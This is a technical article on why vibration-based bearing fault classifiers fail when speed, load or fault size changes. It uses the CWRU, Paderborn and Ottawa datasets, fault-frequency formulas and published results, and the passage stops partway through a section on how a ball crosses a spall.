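# Distribution shift in bearing condition monitoring: why fault classifiers fail on new loads, speeds and fault sizes, and how unreliable predictions are flagged

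## How a vibration classifier works and what distribution shift means

Bearing condition monitoring measures a running machine, usually its vibration, to find bearing damage before the bearings fail. An experienced analyst can often find the damage from a plot, but much recent research instead uses a classifier, a program that learns from recordings of bearings in known condition and then labels each new recording as healthy or as a type of fault. These classifiers often score near 100% in the laboratory but much lower when the speed, the fault size or the bearing itself changes. Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on. In this field, most shifts begin as a mechanical change.

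### From a damaged raceway to a recording

A rolling bearing sits between two machine parts that turn relative to each other and limits the friction between them (University of Bergamo lecture on bearing diagnosis). Usually the inner ring turns with the shaft, the outer ring stays fixed in its housing, and balls or rollers run between them on two tracks called raceways. A cage keeps the balls evenly spaced. Rolling bearings cause 40–70% of failures in electric motors and the drive systems around them, according to statistics cited by Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues (2016) in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems*.

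Even a well-kept bearing eventually wears out through fatigue. Howard described the process in *A Review of Rolling Element Bearing Vibration "Detection, Diagnosis and Prognosis"* (1994). Tiny cracks form under the surface, grow upwards under repeated load, and break off a flake of metal, leaving a pit called a spall. When a loaded ball reaches the spall, the load on the ball drops for an instant, the forces inside the bearing go out of balance, and the ball and raceway knock together. The same thing happens when the next ball arrives.

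Each knock is so short that its force contains a wide range of frequencies. The knock therefore makes the surrounding metal ring at its natural frequencies, or resonances, and the ringing dies away exponentially.

Measuring the knock at the contact itself is rarely practical. Engineers usually fix an accelerometer, a small sensor whose electrical output follows acceleration, to the outside of the casing, as close to the bearing as possible. Howard prefers accelerometers to velocity sensors because the ringing can be very fast and accelerometers cover a wider range of frequencies. The vibration weakens at every joint on the way to the sensor, especially at high frequencies, and the structure's own response reshapes it. Howard calls the result "a poor replica" of the original force. Two machines with identical damage can therefore give quite different recordings just because the metal between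 bearing and sensor differs.

### Fault frequencies

The timing of the knocks survives the journey much better than their shape, and simple geometry predicts it. Suppose the outer ring stands still, the shaft turns $f_r$ times a second and nothing slips. A ball touches a moving surface on one side and a stationary one on the other, so its centre, and the cage with it, moves at the average of the two speeds. Let $d$ be the ball diameter, $D$ the pitch diameter (of the circle through the ball centres) and $\phi$ the contact angle, which is the tilt of the line along which a ball carries its load. The cage then turns at

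$$f_c = \frac{f_r}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$$

With $n$ balls, a fixed point on the outer raceway meets $n f_c$ balls a second. A point on the inner raceway turns the same way as the cage but faster, and meets $n(f_r - f_c)$. These are the outer-race and inner-race fault frequencies, which the literature abbreviates to BPFO and BPFI (ball pass frequency, outer and inner):

$$\mathrm{BPFO} = \frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right), \qquad \mathrm{BPFI} = \frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$$

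A ball also spins about its own axis, at the ball spin frequency

$$\mathrm{BSF} = \frac{D f_r}{2d}\left[1 - \left(\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)^2\right]$$

A defect on a ball strikes the inner and outer raceways once each per spin. The ball fault frequency is therefore twice the ball spin frequency (BSF), as given in *Envelope Analysis for Diagnostics*, an application note from the vibration instrument maker Brüel & Kjær.

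For a worked case, take the most widely used test bearing in this literature, the one at the drive end of the motor at Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio. It is a type 6205, which according to NSK, a bearing manufacturer, has nine balls of 7.938 mm. The pitch diameter is 39.04 mm and the contact angle zero, so $d/D = 0.203$ and

$$\mathrm{BPFO} = \frac{9}{2}(1 - 0.203)\,f_r \approx 3.585\,f_r$$

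Without load, the motor runs at about 1,797 revolutions per minute (rpm), according to Case Western Reserve University's *Normal Baseline Data*. At that speed, or 29.95 turns a second, an outer-race defect produces about 107 impacts a second. An inner-race defect produces impacts at 5.415 times shaft speed, or 162 Hz, and a ball defect at 4.71 times, or 141 Hz.

Real recordings come close to these numbers but don't match them exactly because, as Howard warns, some slip almost always occurs. *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (2015) found peaks near 3.6 and 5.4 times shaft speed in the CWRU recordings. The stronger components of ball faults often coincided with an outer-race or inner-race frequency, which makes ball faults easy to mistake for race faults.

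### The envelope spectrum

The 107 Hz fault frequency is hard to find in an ordinary spectrum, which splits a signal into the frequencies it contains. Much of the energy is at the higher resonant frequency, and the fault frequency appears mainly as the rate at which the ringing grows and fades. Envelope analysis recovers that rate. Howard credits the company Mechanical Technology Inc. with developing it in the 1970s and says it is widely accepted as the best approach for most rotating machinery.

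*Diagnostics 101* (Kim, An and Choi, 2020) provides MATLAB code for the whole procedure. The code first removes steady tones, which come from sources such as the shaft. Because impacts make a signal spiky, it then finds a frequency band in which the signal is unusually spiky and filters out the rest. The Hilbert transform gives the envelope of the filtered signal, which is the slowly varying amplitude of its oscillation. Finally, the code subtracts the envelope's mean and computes its spectrum. The practice signal is a 600 Hz resonance struck ten times a second, with random noise and a steady 13 Hz tone added. The envelope spectrum shows the 10 Hz impact rate, which is what the analyst is looking for.

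Lessmeier and colleagues, who built the Paderborn dataset described below, checked their recordings this way at 1,500 rpm. A bearing with outer-ring damage showed peaks at 76.25 Hz and its multiples, close to the 76.4 Hz the formula gives for eight 6.75 mm balls on a 28.55 mm circle. A bearing with inner-ring damage showed a peak at 123.3 Hz, against a predicted 123.6 Hz, with smaller peaks on either side at intervals of 25 Hz, the shaft speed. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) explains that these smaller peaks appear because an inner-ring defect turns with the shaft. The defect moves in and out of the side of the bearing that carries the load, so its impacts grow and shrink once per turn.

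Machine learning is needed because not every fault is as easy to recognise as these two. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (2023) compares two real outer-ring faults. An expert would immediately find the first from its strong peaks at the expected frequencies, but the envelope spectrum of the second shows no sign of the fault. Howard adds that the separate impacts blur together as a spall spreads, and that a bearing starved of lubricant may seize with little or no warning in its vibration. A classifier might pick up other traces in such cases, but these may be specific to one test rig rather than common to bearings in general.

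### One reading through a classifier

A CWRU recording lasts about ten seconds and is usually sampled 12,000 times a second, which gives roughly 120,000 numbers. The first step is to cut the recording into windows. A typical window of 2,048 samples lasts 0.17 seconds, during which the shaft makes five turns and an outer-race defect produces about 18 impacts.

Window length affects what a classifier can learn. *University of Ottawa constant load and speed rolling-element bearing vibration* (Sehri, Dumond and Bouchard, 2023) provides ready-made training images, each made from 512 samples recorded at 42,000 samples per second. Each image therefore covers 12 milliseconds, while an outer-race defect on the machine used produces an impact every 11 milliseconds. An image that short can show how the metal rings but little about how often something strikes it, so a classifier trained on such images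 has to rely on the ringing, which is the part of the signal that depends most on the machine.

The window can then go into the classifier as a raw signal, a spectrum, a spectrogram or an envelope spectrum. A spectrogram shows how the spectrum changes over the length of the window.

From there, the two main families of method differ. In the older one, engineers decide what to measure. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set of features: the signal's overall strength (its root mean square), the difference between its highest and lowest points, some measures of how spiky and lopsided it is, and the height of the envelope spectrum at each fault frequency and its multiples up to the fifth. A standard algorithm, such as a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then uses these features to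 make a diagnosis.

The newer family uses a convolutional neural network. It slides many short filters along the input, and each filter responds strongly wherever the input resembles its pattern, such as the sudden start of a ring-down. Further layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Training sets the filters automatically to minimise the average error on the labelled windows, so a filter that helps on the training data is kept even if it has nothing to do with damage. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) applies ResNet18, a common network of this type, to spectrograms. *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (2025) combines the families by feeding fault-frequency features and learned features into the same model.

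Either way the last step produces one number per class. A network usually passes its raw class scores $z_k$ through the softmax function,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Raw scores of 0.5 for healthy, 1 for inner race, 4 for outer race and 0 for ball become probabilities of about 0.03, 0.05, 0.91 and 0.02, and the diagnosis is an outer-race fault. The probabilities add up to 1 for any input at all, including a recording of a washing machine. Rosa and colleagues prefer a separate yes-or-no output for each fault type. That arrangement allows two faults at once, and it also allows the answer "none of these".

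### The three main public datasets

Few factories publish recordings of failing bearings, so most research relies on a handful of laboratory datasets. Three of them appear repeatedly in the literature on distribution shift.

| | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 18 faulty in the usual selection, plus one healthy pair | 26 damaged, 6 healthy | 20, each recorded in three states |
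| Origin of damage | Machined | 12 machined, 14 grown in life tests | Grown by running on the rig |
| Location of damage | Inner race, outer race, ball | Inner ring, outer ring, some both | Inner race, outer race, ball, cage |
| Speed | 1,730–1,797 rpm | 900 or 1,500 rpm | 1,750 rpm |
| Load | 0–3 horsepower | 0.1 or 0.7 Nm torque; 400 or 1,000 N radial force | 400 N; none for ball faults |
| Samples per second | 12,000 or 48,000 | 64,000 | 42,000 |

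A team at Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) used electro-discharge machining, which removes metal with sparks, to make single pits in the bearings of a two-horsepower motor. The university's *Apparatus & Procedures* lists pits of 7, 14, 21, 28 and 40 thousandths of an inch across. Most studies use only the three smallest sizes, 0.18 to 0.53 mm, which are all in bearings from one manufacturer. The team attached accelerometers to the motor housing with magnetic bases at the drive end and the fan end, and recorded vibration from each faulty bearing at four motor loads.

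This design causes two problems. It has only one pair of healthy bearings, so any test that includes healthy recordings from both the training and test conditions reuses the same two bearings. Each combination of fault type, fault size and motor end also has only one bearing, so changing the fault size means changing the bearing too.

Paderborn University's data come from 32 bearings of type 6203, from several manufacturers. Lessmeier and colleagues damaged twelve of them deliberately, with spark-cut trenches 0.25 mm long, drilled holes of 0.9 to 3 mm, and rougher pits from a hand-held engraver. To produce natural damage, they ran 108 bearings under heavy radial load with thin oil. Eighteen developed faults, mostly fatigue pits, and fourteen of these were selected for the dataset. The four operating conditions are a basic setting (1,500 rpm, 0.7 Nm of torque, 1,000 N of radial force) and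 three others that each lower one of those values. Each bearing was recorded 20 times for four seconds under each condition, so the 2,560 recordings come from only 32 bearings.

Sehri and colleagues, at the University of Ottawa, instead followed each of 20 bearings through its life, removing the grease to speed up the wear. They took about 50 recordings of each bearing and published three of them per bearing. The healthy recording comes from the first five, the "developing fault" from around the halfway point and the "faulty" one from the last few. The two fault levels are therefore stages in a bearing's life, not measured defect sizes.

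In the Ottawa dataset, some fault types also coincide with other differences between the recordings. The ball-fault recordings are the only ones made without load, so a classifier could learn to detect the missing load and score perfectly on ball faults. The team also changed bearing manufacturer after the first five tests, and bearings 1 to 5 have inner-race faults. If the tests ran in numerical order, the make of the bearing also identifies the inner-race class.

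An older Ottawa dataset is easy to confuse with this one. *Lightweight Ghost Enhanced Feature Attention Network* describes the older dataset as 36 recordings of healthy bearings and bearings with inner-ring or outer-ring faults, taken while the shaft speeds up, slows down, or does one and then the other.

### Distribution shift, defined

Call a window $X$ and its true condition $Y$. As Vieira and colleagues set out, supervised learning assumes an unknown joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$, which fixes how often each combination of signal and condition turns up. Training data are a sample from it. The quantity that matters is the expected error over the whole distribution,

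$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P(X,Y)}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\right]$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ a penalty for wrong answers. Nobody can compute this, so training minimises the average penalty on the sample instead. The substitution works if every example is an independent draw from the same $P(X,Y)$ that will produce the data in use.

Under distribution shift, the training data, or source, follow $P_S(X,Y)$, while the data the classifier has to work on, or target, follow a different distribution $P_T(X,Y)$. A small error on the source does not guarantee a small error on the target. The training and test data can also fail to be independent, for instance when both contain windows from the same physical bearing. The test score is then too high because the test contains too little shift.

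It pays to ask which part of the joint distribution has moved. Two ways of factorising it help:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The inputs can change, so that the same conditions, in the same proportions, produce different signals. The standard example is a slower shaft, which lowers every fault frequency. Textbooks often assume that $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the right diagnosis for a given signal, stays the same, and call this covariate shift. That assumption does not always hold for bearings. On the Paderborn machine, the inner-race frequency at 900 rpm is 74 Hz, close to the outer-race frequency of 76 Hz at 1,500 rpm. Unless the classifier also receives the shaft speed, nearly the same peak calls for two different diagnoses.

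The class shares $P(Y)$ can also change while each condition keeps the same vibration signal. Rosa and colleagues point out that faulty cases greatly outnumber healthy ones in the CWRU data, whereas a real plant has the opposite mix. Suppose a detector catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy readings. On a test set that is 90% faulty, more than 99% of its alarms are correct. In a plant where 1% of readings are faulty but each condition vibrates as before, the same detector raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 readings, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

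The training data may also lack some conditions altogether. The Paderborn life tests produced no damage on the balls, and the machined faults are all on the rings, so a classifier trained on that dataset has outputs only for healthy, inner ring and outer ring. If a bearing has a pitted ball, softmax still divides the probability among those three classes. Separate yes-or-no outputs work a little better, though Vieira and colleagues caution that "no" on every output then means only that no known fault is present.

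Whether a change counts as a shift in the inputs or a new class depends partly on how a researcher writes the labels. For a classifier trained on 7-mil faults, a 21-mil outer-race fault is a change in the inputs if the training label is "outer race", but a new class if the label is "outer race, 7 mil". In a plant, several changes usually happen together. A replacement motor may run at a new speed, have a different path from bearing to sensor, and develop a fault type that no one has recorded before.

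### Accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC

Studies of distribution shift measure the drop in performance in a few standard ways, and the same classifier can look good or poor depending on which one is used. Suppose a classifier labels 100 readings as follows.

| True condition | Diagnosed healthy | Diagnosed inner race | Diagnosed outer race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (80) | 78 | 1 | 1 |
| Inner race (10) | 3 | 6 | 1 |
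| Outer race (10) | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Accuracy is the share of correct diagnoses, here (78 + 6 + 4) / 100, or 88%. That is only 8 percentage points higher than the 80% a program would score by always answering "healthy".

Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight. For each class, precision is the share of its diagnoses that are right, and recall is the share of its true cases that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean,

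$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which stays low if either of them is low. For the outer race, precision is 4 out of 6 and recall 4 out of 10, so F1 is 0.50. The inner race gets 0.67 and the healthy class 0.94. Macro-F1 is the plain average, 0.70. The program that always answers "healthy" gets 0.30.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier's scores separate faulty readings from non-faulty ones. The curve plots the share of faults caught against the share of non-faulty readings wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty reading scores higher than a randomly chosen non-faulty one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose three faulty readings score 0.9, 0.7 and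 0.4, and four non-faulty ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The faulty reading scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

AUROC compares scores within pairs, so it does not depend on how common faults are. Vieira and colleagues recommend it for datasets with imbalanced classes for this reason. AUROC also ignores the scores' absolute values. If a shift halved all seven scores, their order would not change and the AUROC would stay at 0.92, but with the alarm threshold still at 0.5, the classifier would miss all three faults.

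## How changes of speed and load alter the signal

The effect of changing shaft speed is the easiest to predict, because every fault frequency is a fixed multiple of shaft speed. Aalen University's *ball bearing dataset*, for example, lists an outer-race fault frequency of 51.27 Hz for a type 6314 bearing at 1,000 rpm and 102.54 Hz at 2,000 rpm.

The ringing after each impact has the same frequency at any shaft speed, because that frequency depends on the mass and stiffness of the surrounding metal. Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026), in *When Does Domain Adaptation Help on Physical Vibration Sensors?*, could therefore use one filter band, 2 to 6 kHz, to isolate the ringing in Paderborn recordings at both 1,500 and 900 rpm. The time between impacts does change, and is longer when the shaft is slower. If the resonance is at 4 kHz, 52 oscillations fit between outer-race impacts at 1,500 rpm and 87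 at 900 rpm.

### Two speed changes, worked through

In the CWRU data, speed changes only as a side effect of load. The motor slows from 1,797 rpm with no load to 1,730 rpm at 3 horsepower, according to Case Western Reserve University. The Paderborn team deliberately changed the speed, from 1,500 to 900 rpm. With the ball and pitch diameters Lessmeier and colleagues give for the Paderborn bearing, the outer-race frequency is 3.054 times shaft speed and the inner-race frequency is 4.946 times shaft speed.

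| | CWRU, no load to 3 hp | Paderborn, 1,500 to 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|
| Shaft speed (turns per second) | 29.95 → 28.83 | 25 → 15 |
| Outer-race frequency (Hz) | 107.4 → 103.4 | 76.4 → 45.8 |
| Inner-race frequency (Hz) | 162.2 → 156.1 | 123.6 → 74.2 |
| Time between outer-race impacts (ms) | 9.3 → 9.7 | 13.1 → 21.8 |
| Change in every fault frequency | −3.7% | −40% |

Whether a classifier can detect such a change depends on the length of its window. A spectrum of $N$ samples at $f_s$ samples per second has bins $f_s/N$ wide. For a 2,048-sample window at 12,000 samples per second, a bin is 5.9 Hz wide, and the CWRU outer-race peak moves by only 4.0 Hz. (The university's *Bearing Data Center* overview gives 1,720 rpm as the lowest speed, which would make the shift 4.6 Hz.) Higher multiples of the outer-race frequency move further. The fifth moves by 20 Hz, or more than three bins, but the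 first peak, which is usually the strongest, moves by less than one.

Lessmeier and colleagues found that differences in geometry between manufacturers shift the fault frequencies of type 6203 bearings by 1–2%. The whole CWRU speed range is only about twice that.

The Paderborn change is far larger, and it moves each multiple by a different amount. The first three outer-race peaks go from 76, 153 and 229 Hz to 46, 92 and 137 Hz, which compresses the pattern towards zero rather than shifting it along the axis. This is awkward for a convolutional network, because its filters respond to a pattern anywhere along the input but may not respond to it at a different scale.

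A short window can hide the shift in fault frequency caused by a change of speed. At Paderborn's 64,000 samples per second, a window of 2,048 samples lasts 32 milliseconds and gives frequency bins 31 Hz wide, so the first outer-race peak moves by about one bin between 1,500 and 900 rpm. The window holds two or three impacts at 1,500 rpm and one or two at 900 rpm, which is little evidence for judging their spacing.

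### Networks trained at one speed

If all the training data were recorded at 1,500 rpm, "a peak at 76 Hz" and "a peak at 3.05 times shaft speed" describe the outer-race faults equally well. Only the second rule still works when the speed changes, but nothing in the training data favours it. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) has a similar problem with its CWRU data, which come from a single speed. Its method predicts the fault frequency as evidence for the diagnosis, but on these data a network could memorise one number per fault type. The study therefore leaves CWRU out when it evaluates that evidence.

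A classifier might learn to label a peak at 76 Hz as an outer-race fault, a peak at 124 Hz as an inner-race fault, and a spectrum with neither peak as healthy. At 900 rpm, an outer-race fault has its main peak at 46 Hz, so the classifier would label it healthy. An inner-race fault has its main peak at 74 Hz, which the classifier would label an outer-race fault if its frequency bins are wide enough to group 74 Hz with 76 Hz, and healthy if they are not.

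*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* tests this directly on the Paderborn data. The task was to separate healthy bearings from bearings with outer-ring damage. The researchers cut the recordings into quarter-second windows of 16,000 samples and scaled each window to lie between −1 and 1. They trained three networks on 10,950 windows recorded at 1,500 rpm, in which all the faults were machined. The three were a convolutional network; a fully connected network, in which every input sample has its own weights; and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes the signal in order and carries information forward.

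The next two tests used faults grown in life tests, the first at 1,500 rpm and the second at 900 rpm. Comparing these two tests separates the effect of speed from the effect of moving from machined to grown damage.

| Network | Recall, 1,500 rpm | Recall, 900 rpm | Precision, 1,500 rpm | Precision, 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.956 | 0.581 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| LSTM | 0.814 | 0.524 | 0.991 | 0.996 |
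| Fully connected | 0.639 | 0.462 | 0.958 | 0.487 |

The convolutional network and the LSTM failed by missing faults. In the 900 rpm test, 45% of the 3,070 windows were faulty. The convolutional network missed roughly 580 of these 1,380 faulty windows and raised only about five false alarms. A maintenance team would see alarms that were nearly always right and have no sign that the network was missing so many faults.

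The fully connected network did worse. Its figures imply that it flagged about 46% of the faulty windows and 40% of the healthy ones, which is close to chance. The researchers also measured which frequencies in the envelope spectrum drove each fault diagnosis. At 900 rpm all three networks relied little on the true outer-race frequency and its multiples, the fully connected network least of all.

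The near-perfect precision of the other two may be inflated. The window counts suggest that the networks were trained and tested on the same healthy bearings, all six in the Paderborn dataset.

The study also tested a simple rule that uses no network and declares a fault when enough of the envelope's energy lies at the outer-race frequency and its multiples. Its recall was 0.751 at 1,500 rpm and 0.844 at 900 rpm, the latter higher than any network's at that speed. But the researchers chose its threshold separately for each test set, which a plant with no labelled faults at the new speed could not do.

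Nagaswetha and Pathak ran a stricter version of the experiment in 2026, with three classes (healthy, outer race, inner race) and no bearing appearing in both the training and test sets. They compared a convolutional network with a Fourier neural operator, a network that does most of its computation on the frequencies in a signal. They trained both networks on one-second envelope signals from Paderborn's basic setting, at 1,500 rpm, and tested them on each of the three changed settings. For comparison, they also trained the networks on labelled data from the changed setting itself. Guessing would score 0.33.

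| Change of setting | Neural operator | Neural operator, trained on the new setting | Convolutional | Convolutional, trained on the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed down to 900 rpm | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Torque down to 0.1 Nm | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Radial force down to 400 N | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The 0.97 in the first row shows that the signal at 900 rpm contains enough information to find the faults, but the network trained at 1,500 rpm fails to use it. Much like the imaginary classifier above, that network labelled every healthy window correctly but found only 3% of the outer-race faults and 4% of the inner-race faults. One-second windows give frequency bins 1 Hz wide, which may be why inner-race faults at 74 Hz were labelled healthy rather than as outer-race faults at 76 Hz.

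### Speed also changes the strength of the vibration

A change of speed alters more than the positions of the peaks, so correcting those positions only partly solves the problem. When Nagaswetha and Pathak resampled the signals by shaft angle, a technique called order tracking, the neural operator's accuracy at 900 rpm rose only from 0.36 to 0.61. It now detected most of the faults, but its recall on healthy windows fell from 1.00 to 0.24.

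Wheat, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Domain Shifts in Electric Motor Vibration Data for Unseen Operating Conditions*, treat a speed change as two shifts, one in the position of the harmonics and one in the vibration energy. Away from resonances, they expect the energy to rise roughly in a straight line with speed. Near a resonance it can jump, because a multiple of the shaft speed or fault frequency coincides with a natural frequency of the structure. Healthy and faulty bearings also follow different lines, so no single correction factor suits both.

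Differences in overall signal strength cannot fully explain the neural operator's results, because Nagaswetha and Pathak scaled every window to the same variance. After this scaling, the height of the peaks relative to the background can still change with speed.

Wheat and colleagues tested their idea on a belt-starter generator, a motor that starts a car engine and then charges the battery. They trained a classifier at some speeds and loads and tested it at 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 rpm under a 5 Nm load. These settings were at least 1,000 rpm and 5 Nm away from any in training, and the test bearing was never one used in training. The classifier only had to tell healthy bearings from faulty ones.

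Ordinary spectrum features reached 58% accuracy. Envelope spectrum features, which engineers usually favour, reached 34%, worse than a coin toss. Features aligned to shaft speed and corrected for the energy expected at that speed and load reached 94%. They misclassified one of the 18 combinations of six bearings and three speeds, a healthy bearing at 3,000 rpm. The test is small, and it does not show how much the alignment and the energy correction each contributed.

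A classifier can avoid fault frequencies altogether and still fail. Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, used a dataset from Jiangnan University in China, with recordings at 600, 800 and 1,000 rpm. Their windows last 20 milliseconds, between a fifth and a third of a shaft revolution. From each window they computed twelve statistics of strength and shape, such as the root mean square and the peak value, and averaged the predictions of three standard algorithms. They held out each speed in turn and trained on the other two:

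| Speed held out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 600 rpm | 24.66% |
| 800 rpm | 27.10% |
| 1,000 rpm | 40.64% |

Half of the test windows are healthy, so a classifier that always answered "healthy" would be 50% accurate. At 1,000 rpm the combined classifier recognised 21% of the healthy windows. Its accuracy and average recall per class imply that it recognised almost none at 600 or 800 rpm. This is the opposite of the Paderborn failure, where everything was classified as healthy.

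A slower shaft usually vibrates less, so the classifier would be expected to miss faults at 600 rpm, but it raised false alarms instead. This is hard to explain by speed alone. With only one recording per class at each speed, any other difference between recordings would look the same as an effect of speed. The classifier also failed at 800 rpm, which lies between the two training speeds.

In the same experiment, the simplest algorithm, logistic regression, did much better at the two higher speeds than the two algorithms based on decision trees (71% against about 26% at 800 rpm). Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues suggest that the trees learned sharp thresholds that fit only the training speeds.

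Networks can classify faults accurately at varying speeds when the training data cover those speeds. In *Real-Time Vibration-Based Bearing Fault Diagnosis Under Time-Varying Speed Conditions*, Jalonen, Al-Sa'd and colleagues (2023) trained a small convolutional network on recordings from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, in which the speed varied between 680 and 2,460 rpm. The network reached 98.4% accuracy. They cut the recordings into tenth-of-a-second segments and shuffled them before splitting them into training and test sets, so both sets came from the same recordings and covered the same range of speeds. The result is therefore little evidence of how the network would perform at speeds absent from its training data.

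### Load changes peak heights more than peak positions

In this literature, "load" can mean either torque, which twists the shaft, or radial force, which pushes the shaft sideways and presses the balls against the raceways.

Suppose a radial force pushes the inner ring down by a small distance $\delta$, in a bearing with no play. A ball at angle $\psi$ from the direction of the push is squeezed by about $\delta\cos\psi$, and the force between two curved metal surfaces rises with the power 3/2 of the squeeze. The force on that ball is therefore

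$$Q(\psi) = Q_{\max}\cos^{3/2}\psi \qquad \text{for } |\psi| < 90^\circ$$

and zero on the other side of the bearing. The half that carries force is the load zone. Adding up the balls' contributions gives $Q_{\max} \approx 4.37\,F/n$ for a radial force $F$ shared among $n$ balls. In the Paderborn bearing, 1,000 N puts about 546 N on the most heavily loaded ball, and 400 N puts about 219 N on it.

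A lighter load generally produces weaker impacts, because a ball that carries less force hits a defect less hard. An outer-race defect stays in one place, so its position also affects the strength of the impacts. It meets the full force at the centre of the load zone and about 35% of that force at 60° from the centre, while on the far side the balls barely touch it. Case Western Reserve University recorded outer-race defects at three positions around the ring for this reason.

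Because real bearings have some play, a lighter load narrows the load zone. An inner-race defect, which turns with the shaft, then spends a smaller part of each turn in that zone, and the side peaks in its envelope spectrum grow stronger relative to the main peak.

Load hardly moves the peaks. It can shift them slightly through slip, because lightly loaded balls grip the raceways less and may slide instead of roll. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* allows for a 2% difference between calculated and real fault frequencies, or about 1.5 Hz for the Paderborn outer race at 1,500 rpm. A force along the shaft can also shift the peaks by tilting the line of contact. A 15° tilt in the CWRU bearing would raise its outer-race frequency by 0.9%.

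A network that learned amplitudes is therefore more likely to fail when the load changes. If it learned that outer-race faults exceed a certain vibration level at 1,000 N, a fault of the same size may fall below that level at 400 N, as may a small fault that would have been just above it at 1,000 N. A healthy bearing under a heavier load may exceed it.

### What "load" means in the CWRU data

Many studies present a change of load in the CWRU data as a test of robustness. On that test stand, a dynamometer brakes the motor, and the bearings under test support the motor's shaft. The load is therefore a torque, about 12 Nm at three horsepower and 1,730 rpm. A pure torque puts no radial force on a bearing, so most of the radial force must come from the rotor's weight, which is the same at every setting. Misalignment or uneven magnetic pull may add a little, but the university's data tables list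 only horsepower and speed, not radial force.

Its pages give conflicting positions for the load zone. The description of the apparatus puts it at 3 o'clock, but the data table labels the 6 o'clock faults "centered" and the 3 o'clock ones "orthogonal", which implies that it is at 6 o'clock. The weight of a rotor would also put it there.

A change of load in the CWRU data is a 3.7% change of speed plus a change of torque, and it tests little of what a heavier radial force does to a bearing. The accuracy figures are mostly consistent with this. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues held out each CWRU load in turn and got 100% accuracy on three and 92.27% on the fourth, the unloaded motor. At that load, the two tree-based algorithms scored at least 99% and logistic regression scored 69%, whereas logistic regression ranked above them at the higher Jiangnan speeds.

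Some load changes in the CWRU data do reduce accuracy, but a larger change doesn't always reduce it more. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2015), in *Bearing fault diagnosis based on spectrum images of vibration signals*, trained a classifier on images of spectra from one load and tested it on the others. With 0.014-inch faults and one version of the method, training at 1 horsepower and testing at 3 gave about 75% accuracy, because the classifier mistook the inner-race faults, one of the four classes, for ball or outer-race faults. Training with no load and testing at 3 horsepower, a larger change of both speed and torque, gave 100% once there were five training images per class.

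Speed cannot explain that pattern. The shape of the inner-race spectrum differs between particular recordings, and the pictures may exaggerate the difference because the plotting software rescaled each one to its own tallest peak.

The Paderborn data are a better test because the rig has a mechanism for pressing on the bearing, and the team changed radial force and torque separately. In Nagaswetha and Pathak's results, neither change reduced performance much. With the radial force cut by 60%, the neural operator scored 0.93, against 0.97 for the version trained at the lower force. Cutting the torque did not lower its score. The convolutional network scored 0.81 and 0.78, but it did no better when trained on the new setting, so those scores reflect a weaker network and not the change of load.

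This test is easier in one respect because they scaled every window to the same variance, so a weaker impact under 400 N could not simply look like a smaller fault. A classifier that uses root mean square or peak height directly can mistake one for the other.

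## How fault size and fault origin alter the signal

Fault frequencies don't change as a defect grows, so a pit three times as long still produces the same number of impacts per second. According to *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, the three usual pit sizes in the CWRU data share one theoretical frequency for each fault location. A classifier that relied only on those frequencies could handle a new fault size without retraining, as long as the impacts were strong enough to detect. Fault size does affect the strength of the impacts and the shape of the ringing, but so do other factors.

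### How a ball crosses a spall

Singh, Howard and Hansen (2015), in *An extensive review of vibration modelling of rolling element bearings*, describe two events when a ball crosses a spall, whereas the simplest models of a damaged bearing treat each impact as one instantaneous knock. As the ball enters over the near edge, it gradually loses the load it was carrying. As it exits near the far edge, the raceways squeeze it again and it strikes them alternately in a burst of short impacts. In the researchers' own simulation, the energy of the entry lay below 3 kHz and most of the energy of the exit lay between 10 and 25 kHz. The exit also produces larger forces, which helps explain why spalls lengthen in the direction the balls roll.

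The time between the two events grows with the defect. If the ball never touches the floor of the spall, it strikes the far edge when its centre is about halfway across. For a defect of length $L$ on the outer raceway, the gap is therefore about

$$\tau \approx \frac{L}{2v}, \qquad v = \pi f_c (D + d)$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the point of contact moves along the raceway. In the CWRU drive-end bearing at 1,797 rpm, $v$ is 1.76 metres a second.

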